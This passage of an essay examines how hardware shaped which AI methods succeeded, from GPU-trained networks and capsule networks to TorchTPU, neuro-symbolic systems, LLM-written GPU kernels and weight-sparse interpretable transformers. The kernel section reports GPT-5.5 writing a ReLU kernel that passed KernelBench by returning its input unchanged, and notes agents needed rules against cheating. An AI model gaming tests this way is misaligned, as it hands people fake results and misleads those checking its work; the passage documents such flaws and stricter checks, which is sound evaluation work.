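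Programming a graphics card was also hard. Until 2007, researchers had to express a calculation as drawing operations, with matrices stored as surface textures. NVIDIA then released CUDA, which let them write more conventional code, and the reported gains grew much larger. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The card cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Earlier deep belief networks typically had between one and four million weights. The speed-up fell to about tenfold for a version that split the image into overlapping patches, because this version replaced a few large matrix products with many small ones.

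The most telling experiment ran almost entirely existing methods on a GPU. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a plain network with several layers and 12 million weights, using ordinary backpropagation. Many researchers believed that this could not work, because gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers. The team used an older type of neuron and simple random starting weights, and expanded the training set by stretching and rotating the images. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, and its 0.35% error rate beat the previous record of 0.39%. Training took 114.5 hours on one GPU. At the reported 40-fold speed-up, the same run would have taken about six months on a CPU, which probably explains why nobody had tried it.

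A year later, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) applied the same approach to convolutional networks. One pass through the training data took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU.

| Work | Year | Task | Speed relative to a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung | 2004 | Running a small trained network | 20 times |
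| Steinkraus and colleagues | 2005 | Training a two-layer network | Up to 3.3 times |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | 2006 | Convolutional networks | 3.1 to 4.1 times |
| Raina and colleagues | 2009 | Training layers of deep belief networks | 12 to 72 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 2010 | Training plain deep networks | 40 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 2011 | Training convolutional networks | 10 to 60 times |

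These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers used different processors and put different amounts of effort into their CPU programs.

In 2012, a convolutional network now known as AlexNet changed the field. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes how the network, which had 60 million weights, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It was too large for the 3 GB of memory on one GTX 580 GPU, so the team split it across two and trained it for five to six days. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Dean notes that no other team used a neural network that year, and that the vast majority did the next.

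The 2011 work by Cireşan and colleagues set its records on image datasets smaller than ImageNet, although Hooker also credits it with a jump in performance on ImageNet. The 2011 ImageNet winner still relied on hand-designed features.

### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's 12 GPUs

Hooker compares two projects from 2012 and 2013 to show how much the right chip mattered. The earlier project, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), appeared at a conference in 2012 and became famous for a network that learned to recognise cats. Researchers from Google and Stanford trained the network on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker writes that a paper published a year later solved the same task with "only two CPU cores and four GPUs".

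The later paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), gives different figures. Each server had four GPUs and two quad-core processors, for a total of eight CPU cores. Hooker's description roughly fits one server, with processors miscounted as cores, but the team needed three to reproduce the Google result. They also trained a much larger network on all 16 of their servers.

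| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues, smaller network | Coates and colleagues, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| CPU cores | 16,000 | 24 | 128 |
| GPUs | none | 12 | 64 |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Accuracy of the best neuron at detecting faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

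The corrected comparison is still striking, as is the difference in price. The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported that Google's system cost about $1 million and the GPU system $20,000. The $20,000 probably covers three servers, since sixteen would cost only $1,250 each, including graphics cards. But the comparison also shows that enough CPUs could train such a network. By 2012, unsuitable hardware made this too expensive for most university laboratories, but not for Google.

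Besides using GPUs, the Stanford system differed from Google's in the connections between its machines and in its neural network. Coates and colleagues needed InfiniBand, a fast type of network connection, because copying one GPU's worth of weights over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds. In Google's design, each neuron received input from its own small window of the image, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero. The Stanford team's first program for this pattern reached 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. The researchers then gave whole blocks of neurons the same window, which turned the calculation into a set of smaller dense matrix products and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion. This is direct, if small-scale, evidence for Hooker's mechanism, because the team chose a network structure for its speed on the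 chip.

### How much of the delay hardware explains

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) discusses the hardware lottery alongside other explanations for why neural networks took fifty years to become dominant. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers, proved in the 1960s that shallow networks could not represent some complex tasks, which persuaded two generations of researchers to avoid neural networks in general. Many people also believed that networks with more layers were too unstable to train or would get stuck in poor solutions.

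Cireşan and colleagues' 2010 experiment is good evidence that hardware had helped sustain the second belief. An old method worked once it had enough computing time, and before graphics cards few people had the computing power to find that out. Prejudice also played a part. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time of their own success, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought offered no insight into how to design a vision system. A decisive win in a respected contest changed that opinion, which a faster chip would not have done directly.

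The researchers involved mostly agree that computing power was essential, but they don't all mean that CPUs were the wrong kind of chip. Dean gives much of the credit to two decades of general improvement in processors, and says GPUs provided the last step. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the networks of the 1980s needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress might matter more than algorithmic progress, but added that the future belonged to methods that combined the two.

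Dean's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of progress contributed. CPU performance doubled every 18 months until 2003 and every two years from then until 2010. That makes about twelve doublings between 1990 and 2010, or a factor of roughly 4,600. Moving from a CPU to a GPU then added a factor of 10 to 70. A chip sold in 1990 that trained neural networks 60 times as fast as the CPUs of its day would still have been hundreds to thousands of times slower than a GPU from 2010, which is consistent with what happened to the Connection Machine.

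A 60-fold advantage equals about six doublings, or nine to twelve years of CPU improvement. If good neural-network chips had been cheap and common all along, a network like AlexNet might have been practical soon after 2000 instead of in 2012. The unsuitability of CPUs could then explain about half of the 23 years between LeCun's 1989 network and AlexNet. For the rest of that time, computers of every kind were too slow. A method delayed for this reason needs too much computation for any chip of its time, so the hardware lottery does little to explain its neglect.

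Even half may be too much, because without a large dataset, networks trained on GPUs would have had little to learn from. ImageNet dates from 2009, and the contest version had about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Earlier collections had tens of thousands. In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues used GPUs to train a deep convolutional network on one of these, CIFAR-10, but only reduced the record error rate from 20.4% to 19.5%. Shifting the training images slightly to create new examples made more difference, cutting the error from about 29% to 20%. AlexNet's lead over its rivals on ImageNet was far larger than the 0.9-point improvement on CIFAR-10. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that GPUs needed large datasets to be fully useful. Saphra and colleagues report a similar limit in machine translation, which is still not possible for most of the world's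 7,000 or so languages because there is too little text.

Training methods also improved in the same years. AlexNet's neurons used the simple ReLU function instead of the older, S-shaped tanh. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with ReLU reached a given training error in one-sixth of the passes through the data, a larger saving than a graphics card provided in 2006. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLU. They also used dropout, then a recent technique, which randomly switches off neurons during training to stop the network from memorising its examples. Better ways of setting the starting weights helped other researchers train deep networks, but the 2010 digit experiment succeeded without them.

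The neural network revival is not a clean test of whether researchers adopt a method they already know is good once it becomes practical to run. Programs for running neural networks on graphics cards existed from 2004 but attracted only modest interest. Most vision researchers switched after the 2012 contest, which showed them both how well the method worked and a practical way to run it. Krizhevsky and colleagues also released their GPU code, which made the method easier to try.

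### The ideas that histories leave out

Neural networks are a famous example of the hardware lottery because they recovered. Suppose researchers abandon a hundred ideas that run too slowly, cheap hardware later arrives for ten of them, and one turns out to be excellent. Historians will write about that one and give much less attention to the nine that disappointed, and nobody will know how many of the other ninety were any good. Successes like this show that hardware can hold back a good idea for years, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a particular neglected idea is worth reviving. Any argument that a safety method resembles neural networks in 1990 has the same problem, because many bad ideas also resembled them then.

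Convolutional networks were already among the best methods for reading handwriting before graphics cards made them fast, so their supporters could point to a real success on a small problem. Other small tests were misleading because they made deep networks seem no better than shallow ones at first. Le and colleagues suspected that researchers had removed the conditions in which depth helps by cutting down their models and datasets to save time. Good small-scale results are therefore a reason to spend more on a neglected method, but poor ones are weaker evidence against it if the method depends on size.

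Deep belief networks had suitable hardware and still lost to other methods. Their training consists largely of dense matrix products, and Raina and colleagues sped it up by as much as 72 times, as large a gain as any that neural networks received in those years. Raina and colleagues hoped that larger models and more unlabelled data would bring major improvements. But in 2010 and 2011 Cireşan and colleagues set their records without any unsupervised training, and AlexNet learned directly from labelled photographs. Coates and colleagues also trained networks layer by layer without labels, and their larger network, which had six times as many weights as their smaller one, was worse at detecting faces, bodies and cats. They concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Learning without human labels later succeeded on a huge scale in language models that predict the next word,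 but by then researchers had dropped the layer-by-layer method that GPUs had made practical in 2009.

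## Measurements: what it costs to leave the standard tools

Chips, datasets and training methods all improved in the years before 2012, so it is hard to say how much any one of them had held neural networks back. It is easier to measure how much slower an unusual method runs on current machines, because someone can write the program and time it.

### Capsule networks

Paul Barham and Michael Isard ran into this problem while researching capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks for recognising images. They described it in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019).

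A neuron in an ordinary network outputs one number, roughly how strongly it detects some feature. A capsule outputs a short vector or a small matrix, which can also describe the feature's position, angle or size. In a common version, each capsule i in one layer multiplies its output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ to predict the output of each capsule j in the next layer. Capsule j then takes a weighted sum of these predictions:

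sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

Even after training, the network recomputes the weights cᵢⱼ for every image. It compares each prediction with the combined result, raises the weights of the predictions that agree with it, and repeats this a few times. If the capsules for an eye and a mouth both predict a face in the same place and at the same angle, the capsule for a face responds strongly. Supporters hoped this would help networks recognise objects from unfamiliar viewpoints.

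An ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers and immediately adds up the products, so programmers can rewrite it as one large dense matrix product. A convolutional capsule layer replaces each of those multiplications with a small matrix product, and the repeated comparison needs the separate predictions as well as their sum. The hand-tuned kernels for convolution did not support these extra dimensions. Barham and Isard could run the calculation reasonably efficiently on a CPU but not on a GPU or TPU.

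They first tried tools that generate kernels automatically. As a check, they gave one of these tools, Tensor Comprehensions, an ordinary two-dimensional convolution. After an hour's search, its kernel reached only an eighth of peak performance. GPUs are very well suited to convolution, so the shortfall came from the tool, not the chip. The tool did better on capsules, where it took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat a hand-tuned CUDA version. But a full model needs many kernels, and a researcher may want to change them several times a day.

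The easiest and fastest way to build the capsule layer was to use operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already had. This meant copying and rearranging the data to suit them, which moved about a hundred times more data than the calculation required. On an H100, reading a gigabyte from main memory takes about 0.3 milliseconds, and reading a hundred gigabytes takes about 30. A purpose-built kernel could avoid nearly all of that data movement.

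Barham and Isard complained more broadly that each part of the system gives people a reason not to change the others. Kernel writers tune a few large operations for a few fixed memory layouts, and programming languages are then designed around those operations. Nobody has much reason to write a flexible compiler, because no popular language would use it. They wrote that researchers face a "performance cliff" when they try a calculation that nobody has yet identified as important.

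### Moving ordinary code to another chip

Capsule networks are one example, which Barham and Isard chose because it had given them trouble. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the problem more systematically by checking how many functions in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the three main frameworks, would still work when moved between a GPU and a TPU.

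They listed every function in each library, 2,898 of them in PyTorch, and ranked them by how often they appeared in a large public collection of Python code. From each library they took the 20 most used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After removing duplicates and functions they couldn't sensibly test, they had 63 to 65 per library. They adapted the libraries' own tests and ran them on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a Google v3-8 TPU. They counted a function as a complete failure if it didn't run at all, and as a partial failure if it passed only some of its tests.

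| Framework | Functions tested | Failed wholly or partly on the GPU | Failed wholly or partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 63 | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 65 | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 63 | 2% | 3% |

Many of the PyTorch functions that did run on the TPU were far slower than on the GPU. Mince and colleagues could compare speeds for 43 of them, and 81.4% took more than ten times as long. A sorting function slowed the most, from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds. Two-dimensional convolution, which both chips handle well, took only about 1.5 times as long.

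The JAX results suggest that the TPU itself was not the cause. Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 91.8% of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU. PyTorch ran on the TPU through a separate add-on library, which lacked some operations and number formats and could not prepare new data while the chip was working.

The tests also make the slowdowns look worse than they would be in a long training run. A TPU program must be compiled for the array shapes it uses, and data must travel from the CPU to the chip. These delays can take up nearly all of a test that lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a training run repeats the same step thousands of times. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests differ from normal use in this way. The early work on a new idea may be closer to the test conditions, because exploratory runs are often short and change often.

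On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed, slightly more than the overall rate. This fits the hardware lottery less well, because if companies supported popular ideas first, rare functions should fail more often than common ones. In this case the failures affected everyone who used an unpopular combination of framework and chip, whatever idea they were working on.

### What TorchTPU changed

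The figures for PyTorch on TPUs are now out of date. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes a replacement for the old add-on. Google began developing TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and released it as open source in October 2026. With the old add-on, users had to rewrite parts of their code, compilation was slow, and operations could not run one at a time, as they normally do in PyTorch. With TorchTPU, moving a model to a TPU can be as simple as replacing "cuda" with "tpu" in the code.

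Progress was quick once the companies had committed engineers to it. In April, *Running PyTorch natively on Google TPUs* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026) reported a test of 4,315 models from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in which 68.8% ran. Fourteen missing operations caused 289 of the failures, and most of the others came from problems with scripts, systems or the models themselves. By October, TorchTPU supported about 450 basic operations, and its developers had tested it on the 5,000 most downloaded models.

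Google also says TorchTPU reached up to 52% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed when training Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (智东西, 2026).

Some of the slowdown from a poor fit with the hardware remains. In van Greunen and colleagues' tests, one training step of a small Gemma model took 0.64 seconds when the TPU received operations one at a time and 0.047 seconds when the software compiled the whole step. A method that must stop between operations to inspect or change values may lose part of that 14-fold speedup. In April, changes in the shape of the data still triggered slow recompilation, which Google's engineers listed as an open problem.

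Model designs also reflect the chip their designers had in mind. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention keys often have a length of 64, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256. Such a model will run on a TPU, but not at full speed unless someone redesigns it.

TorchTPU shows that a large company can remove much of a software barrier in little more than a year. Google had a strong reason to try, since it rents out TPUs and most AI developers use PyTorch. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports that Amazon opened a public test of similar software for its own chips at the same time. No company has a similar reason to support an operation that only a few safety researchers want. Success with the most downloaded models is also weak evidence about operations those models don't use.

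GPUs and TPUs are also similar, because both devote most of their arithmetic to dense matrix products, so moving between them is a small departure from the standard stack. TPUs also contain separate units, called SparseCores, for irregular memory access. Their main use is looking up entries in huge tables, which recommendation systems do constantly, so companies do build hardware for irregular work when a large industry needs it.

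### Symbolic reasoning on a GPU

Neuro-symbolic systems depart further from the standard tools by combining a neural network with explicit rules, logic or probability calculations. The hope is that people can inspect and check the reasoning, which makes these systems attractive for some safety purposes. In *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) timed each part of seven such systems on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. The symbolic part took between 27% and 92% of the running time.

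The highest figure came from NVSA, a system that solves visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a grid. A neural network identifies the shapes, and the symbolic part represents them as long vectors, which it multiplies and adds element by element to find the puzzle's rule. One task took 380 seconds. The symbolic part performed only 19% of the arithmetic but took 92.1% of the time, so its operations took, on average, roughly 50 times as long as those in the neural part.

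*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer systems on an A6000, a more powerful GPU. The table gives measurements from both papers.

| Operation | GPU | Compute throughput, % of maximum | Memory bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in NVSA | RTX 2080 Ti | 95.1% | 14.9% |
| Element-by-element vector step in NVSA | RTX 2080 Ti | 3.0% | 90.9% |
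| Matrix multiplication | A6000 | 96.8% | 39.8% |
| Logic | A6000 | 14.7% | 70.3% |
| Bayesian calculation | A6000 | 31.1% | 68.0% |

The vector steps are memory-bound, like the product of a matrix and a single vector. Logic operations also leave some GPU threads idle. A GPU runs threads in groups that carry out the same instruction together, so when a rule sends threads in a group down different branches, some have to wait. On average, only about 54% of the threads in a group did useful work during logic operations, compared with 96% during matrix multiplication.

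One of the six newer systems, R²-Guard, is a safety tool. It detects unsafe content by passing a language model's judgements through logical rules and a probabilistic model. The parts outside the neural network took 62.7% of its running time. If they took no time, R²-Guard would run about 2.7 times as fast, so the poor fit with the hardware slows it by at most that factor. A slowdown of this size matters to a company that checks every message, but it is far smaller than the tenfold and hundredfold slowdowns above and would hardly stop anyone from studying the method.

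Wan and colleagues also designed a co-processor for this kind of reasoning, to work alongside the GPU. Its arithmetic units are arranged in trees that match the structure of logical and probabilistic formulas. They report that it runs 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and small embedded GPUs, while covering six square millimetres and drawing about two watts. Part of the improvement may come from their software, which removes redundant steps before the chip runs the computation. The neural network would still run on the GPU, so R²-Guard as a whole could speed up by at most a factor of 2.7.

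The design is good evidence that some of the slowdown comes from the type of chip, because a small amount of suitable hardware removes it. Faster hardware would help less with other slowdowns. Wan and colleagues found that logical reasoning scaled poorly because the number of possibilities can grow exponentially, as it can in exact formal verification. If each yes-or-no choice doubles the work, a chip 50 times as fast can handle only five more choices in the same time.

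### Can AI write the missing kernels?

Barham and Isard needed kernels that nobody had written. Language models can now write such kernels, which could greatly reduce the work of trying an unusual method. The standard test is KernelBench, which has 250 problems: 100 involve a single operation, 100 a chain of operations, and 50 a complete network. For each problem, a model receives a working PyTorch program and must write a faster GPU version. The benchmark runs both on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs match within a set tolerance, and compares the times.

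Some of the high scores on this test are false. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as the test data. All the test inputs were positive, so the benchmark accepted the answer and recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found another flaw. The benchmark allowed each output to differ from the correct one by a fixed amount. On four of the 60 problems they examined, every correct output was smaller than that amount, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. One kernel in their own results scored a 283-fold speed-up after filling in only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it only because no GPU could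 move the data that fast. Another incorrect kernel, which split each row into 384 pieces and processed them separately, was their best result for two days.

Both groups then built stricter checks. Zhang and colleagues also ran each kernel on inputs that they had tripled, divided by a hundred, or changed in sign. They timed the kernels against PyTorch with the GPU's tensor cores switched on, which the original benchmark had left off for these calculations. GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, slower than the code its kernels replaced. The fairer comparison caused most of the drop on longer chains of operations, and cheating accounted for more of it on single operations.

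Agarwal and colleagues measured errors relative to the size of the correct answer, checked how much of the output each kernel had written, and timed everything again. On 56 single-operation problems, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% and achieved confirmed speed-ups on 22 problems, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times. The best open-weight model they tried wrote correct kernels for 30.4% and achieved confirmed speed-ups on three.

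These tests gave the models little or no chance to learn from their mistakes. Systems that repeatedly write, test and revise a kernel do much better. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), coding agents beat kernels from FlashInfer, a widely used library, without any human-written GPU code. People still had to set explicit rules against cheating and redirect the agents when they got stuck.

FlashAttention is harder to improve because experts had worked on it for years. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that the second version (2023) reached 50 to 73% of an A100's peak and the third (2024) reached 85% of an H100's. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent system called KernelSeek that wrote its own versions for NVIDIA's two latest chip designs at the time. Both were faster on average than the official versions. Compared with the fastest alternative available for each case, including NVIDIA's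 own library, the speedup fell to 1.10 times on the older design and 1.07 times on the newer one.

In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) ran more than a thousand agents at once on SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark for NVIDIA's B200. The agents started with only the PyTorch definitions and produced correct kernels for all 235 problems. A program outside the language model checked each kernel for correctness. On the 209 public problems, the kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference code, which is a weaker baseline than the best expert code. In November 2026 the system led three of the benchmark's public rankings. Dumoulin found that the supply of reliable timings limited progress more than the number of agents did.

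Most of this effort goes into operations that experts have already optimised, where little improvement is left. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if an operation takes a share s of a program's running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the program saves s(1 − 1/σ) of its time. In a transformer with 70 billion weights, operations that a generated kernel could plausibly improve took only 8.9% of the time, and the realistic saving was 1.3%. In a recommendation system, such operations took 58.2% of the time. The best kernel there looked up entries in eight tables at once and ran 6.9 times as fast as the standard code.

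Nobody has spent years tuning unpopular safety methods, so they should resemble the recommendation system more than the transformer. That would make automated kernel writing most useful for the methods that the hardware lottery has hurt, though this advantage isn't certain. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tested generated kernels on 176 tasks and found that correctness depended heavily on the type of task, with the worst results where distant parts of a calculation had to agree. Safety researchers would also need to check the kernels carefully. Data attribution, for example, works with gradients, which are often so small that a test with a fixed tolerance might accept a kernel that returned only zeros.

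### Costs that better software can't remove

A person or an AI writing kernels can add a missing operation, avoid needless copying and fuse successive steps. Most of the overhead Barham and Isard measured came from problems that can be fixed this way. So did most of the PyTorch failures on TPUs, as TorchTPU later showed.

Some of NVSA's running time is easier to cut than the rest. Data transfers took around half of it, and copying from the CPU to the GPU took over 80% of that half. A better program might keep the data on the GPU or copy it while other work continued. But NVSA's main vector step already used 90.9% of the available memory bandwidth, so a perfect kernel that moved the same data could run only 1.1 times as fast. A larger speedup would require merging that step with others, finding an algorithm that needs less data, or using a chip with faster memory.

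Agarwal and colleagues give an even clearer case from ordinary training. After each step, the optimiser must read every weight and its gradient, then write the new weight back. For a model with 14.7 billion weights, this moves 88 gigabytes of data, which should take about 59 milliseconds at the memory speed they could achieve. The existing code took 56 milliseconds, so no kernel that does the same job on the same GPU can be much faster.

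Reducing the engineering a method needs could still change which methods researchers choose. In the earlier budget example, a group with 25 units preferred method A, with its 22% chance of success, because method B first needed 20 units of engineering. If agents cut the engineering to 15 units, the group could make five attempts at B, for a 23% chance. At 2 units it could make 11 attempts, for a 43% chance. A fairly small reduction in engineering would therefore be enough to make B worthwhile for each group, without anyone organising groups to share the work. Before 2026, a researcher who avoided a method because its kernels were missing was often making a sensible choice. That reason is now weaker, but the reasons to avoid methods that need more memory traffic, more training runs or an exponential search have not changed.

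### Price and value

Researchers can't tell from these timings alone whether an unusual method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the answer can change as rival methods improve. Wan and colleagues (2024) report 98.8% accuracy for NVSA on reasoning puzzles, compared with 89.0% for GPT-4. That was a real advantage at the time, but much stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

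The main attraction of capsule networks was that they were supposed to cope better than ordinary networks with changes to an image. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (Gu, 2021) compared the two designs component by component on three kinds of robustness and found no such advantage. Larger capsule networks might have done better, but the missing kernels made them hard to test. On the available evidence, capsule networks are the best-documented case of a method held back by the performance cliff, but they were not obviously better than the convolutional networks that beat them.

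## A training experiment: transformers with most weights set to zero

Weight-sparse transformers are a stronger example of the hardware lottery than capsule networks, and they come from safety research. Nearly every weight in these models is exactly zero, and the zeros are scattered, which makes it easier to trace what the remaining weights do but harder for GPUs to run the models efficiently. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported how much simpler the models were to understand and how much extra computation they needed.

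In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons take part in many unrelated tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an alternative that has many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

### Training and pruning the models

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then steadily fewer over the first half of training, because reducing the number gradually produced better models. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. A GPT-2-style network of the usual size has about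 400 million weights in its layers, so about 400,000 would remain. They also set about three-quarters of the activations to zero.

The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in a piece of Python. One task is choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Another is tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different code follows each. For every task, an optimiser searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

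A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the main vector. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that were equally good at predicting Python code in general, and the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Making a model sparser simplified its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making a model wider without changing the number of nonzero weights simplified its circuits and also improved its predictions.

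### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first MLP encode information for the later steps. One activates positively at an opening quotation mark, single or double, which indicates where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, which indicates which kind opened the string.

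A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. The last token's query is a constant positive number, so its product with the key is largest at the opening quotation mark. Softmax gives that position most of the weight, so the head copies the value from there to the last token. The model predicts a double quotation mark if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit.

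Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on a second circuit. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the earlier tokens. A long list should dilute that average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the explanation led the researchers to a weakness that also exists in ordinary models.

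The team studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation-mark circuit. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the team left out of the description add 1,217 more.

### A thousand multiplications for one useful weight

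Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this computation is multiplication by zero. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a GPU that processes the whole matrix does 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result. The training method also wastes some computation because it leaves many neurons that never activate.

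A GPU could skip the zeros if they filled whole blocks, but these zeros are scattered. The H100 has a dedicated unit for copying contiguous blocks out of main memory, and its tensor cores multiply blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, so the GPU could almost never skip one. About 77% of 16-by-16 blocks would be empty, but skipping those would cut the arithmetic only about fourfold.

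NVIDIA's 2:4 structured sparsity doesn't help much either, because it can at most double the speed of the arithmetic. The chip skips two zeros in each group of four weights, even if the other two are also zero. When only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip therefore does 500 multiplications for each useful one. Gao and colleagues tried 2:4 sparsity and usually got less than a twofold speedup. It helped most when between 1% and 50% of the weights were nonzero.

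### When skipping the zeros pays

The other option is to leave the tensor cores idle and multiply only the nonzero weights on the general-purpose cores. If a share f of the weights is nonzero, the tensor cores still perform every operation, at 989 trillion a second, while the general-purpose cores perform only a share f of them, at about 60 trillion a second. The two take the same time when f/60 = 1/989, which gives f ≈ 6%. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose cores were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

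The 6% estimate assumes that the cores never wait for data. In a dense product, the GPU uses each number in at least 128 multiplications after copying it. In a sparse product, each nonzero weight needs activations from a different place, and the program may use an activation only once before fetching another. A 16-bit activation takes up two bytes and would then be used in one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. The memory inside an H100's multiprocessors supplies about 33 trillion bytes a second and the L2 cache about 12 trillion, so the cores would be limited to about 33 trillion operations a second when reading from the multiprocessors' memory and 12 trillion when reading from the L2 cache.

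The program must also read the position of every nonzero weight, and threads with few weights to process wait for those with many. *Libra* (2025) reports that two sparse multiplication programs reached between 4.1 and 8.5 trillion operations a second on an H100. For each speed, the table gives the share of nonzero weights below which skipping the zeros would be faster than a dense product at full speed.

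| What limits the sparse arithmetic | Trillion operations per second | Faster than dense below |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of the general-purpose cores | 60 | 6.1% nonzero |
| Memory inside the multiprocessors | 33 | 3.3% |
| L2 cache | 12 | 1.2% |
| Speeds reported in *Libra* | 4.1 to 8.5 | 0.4% to 0.9% |

These thresholds are approximate. The test matrices in *Libra* come from scientific computing, and their zeros may form different patterns from those in a language model. Real dense programs also run below peak speed, which would raise every threshold by about a fifth. But the measured speeds are close to what Gao and colleagues found, so slow access to scattered data can explain most of the gap between 6% and 1%.

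Better software can raise the threshold somewhat. *Acc-SpMM* (2025) describes a sparse multiplication program that ran 1.58 times as fast as NVIDIA's library on an H100, averaged over ten matrices. A gain of that size would raise a 1% threshold to about 1.6%. Sparsity helps more when a GPU generates text for a single user, because reading the weights then takes most of the time. If each nonzero weight needs two bytes for its value and two for its position, a sparse format reduces memory traffic whenever fewer than half the weights are nonzero.

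Sparse arithmetic can't speed up every part of training. Each training step computes three equally large products for each weight matrix. The one that gives the gradient for the weights multiplies two dense matrices, and the method needs the whole result to choose which weights to keep. Even if the other two products took no time, this one would limit the speed-up in matrix arithmetic to a factor of three. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the choice of weights or spreading it over many steps. Their optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, including those at zero, and training got worse when they discarded most of these averages.

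### Would a different chip solve the problem?

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. A sparse chip needs wiring that can bring any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip would use for more multipliers. If they are right, sparse models would still be less efficient even if the industry had built its hardware for them from the beginning, so a hardware lottery can explain at most part of the gap.

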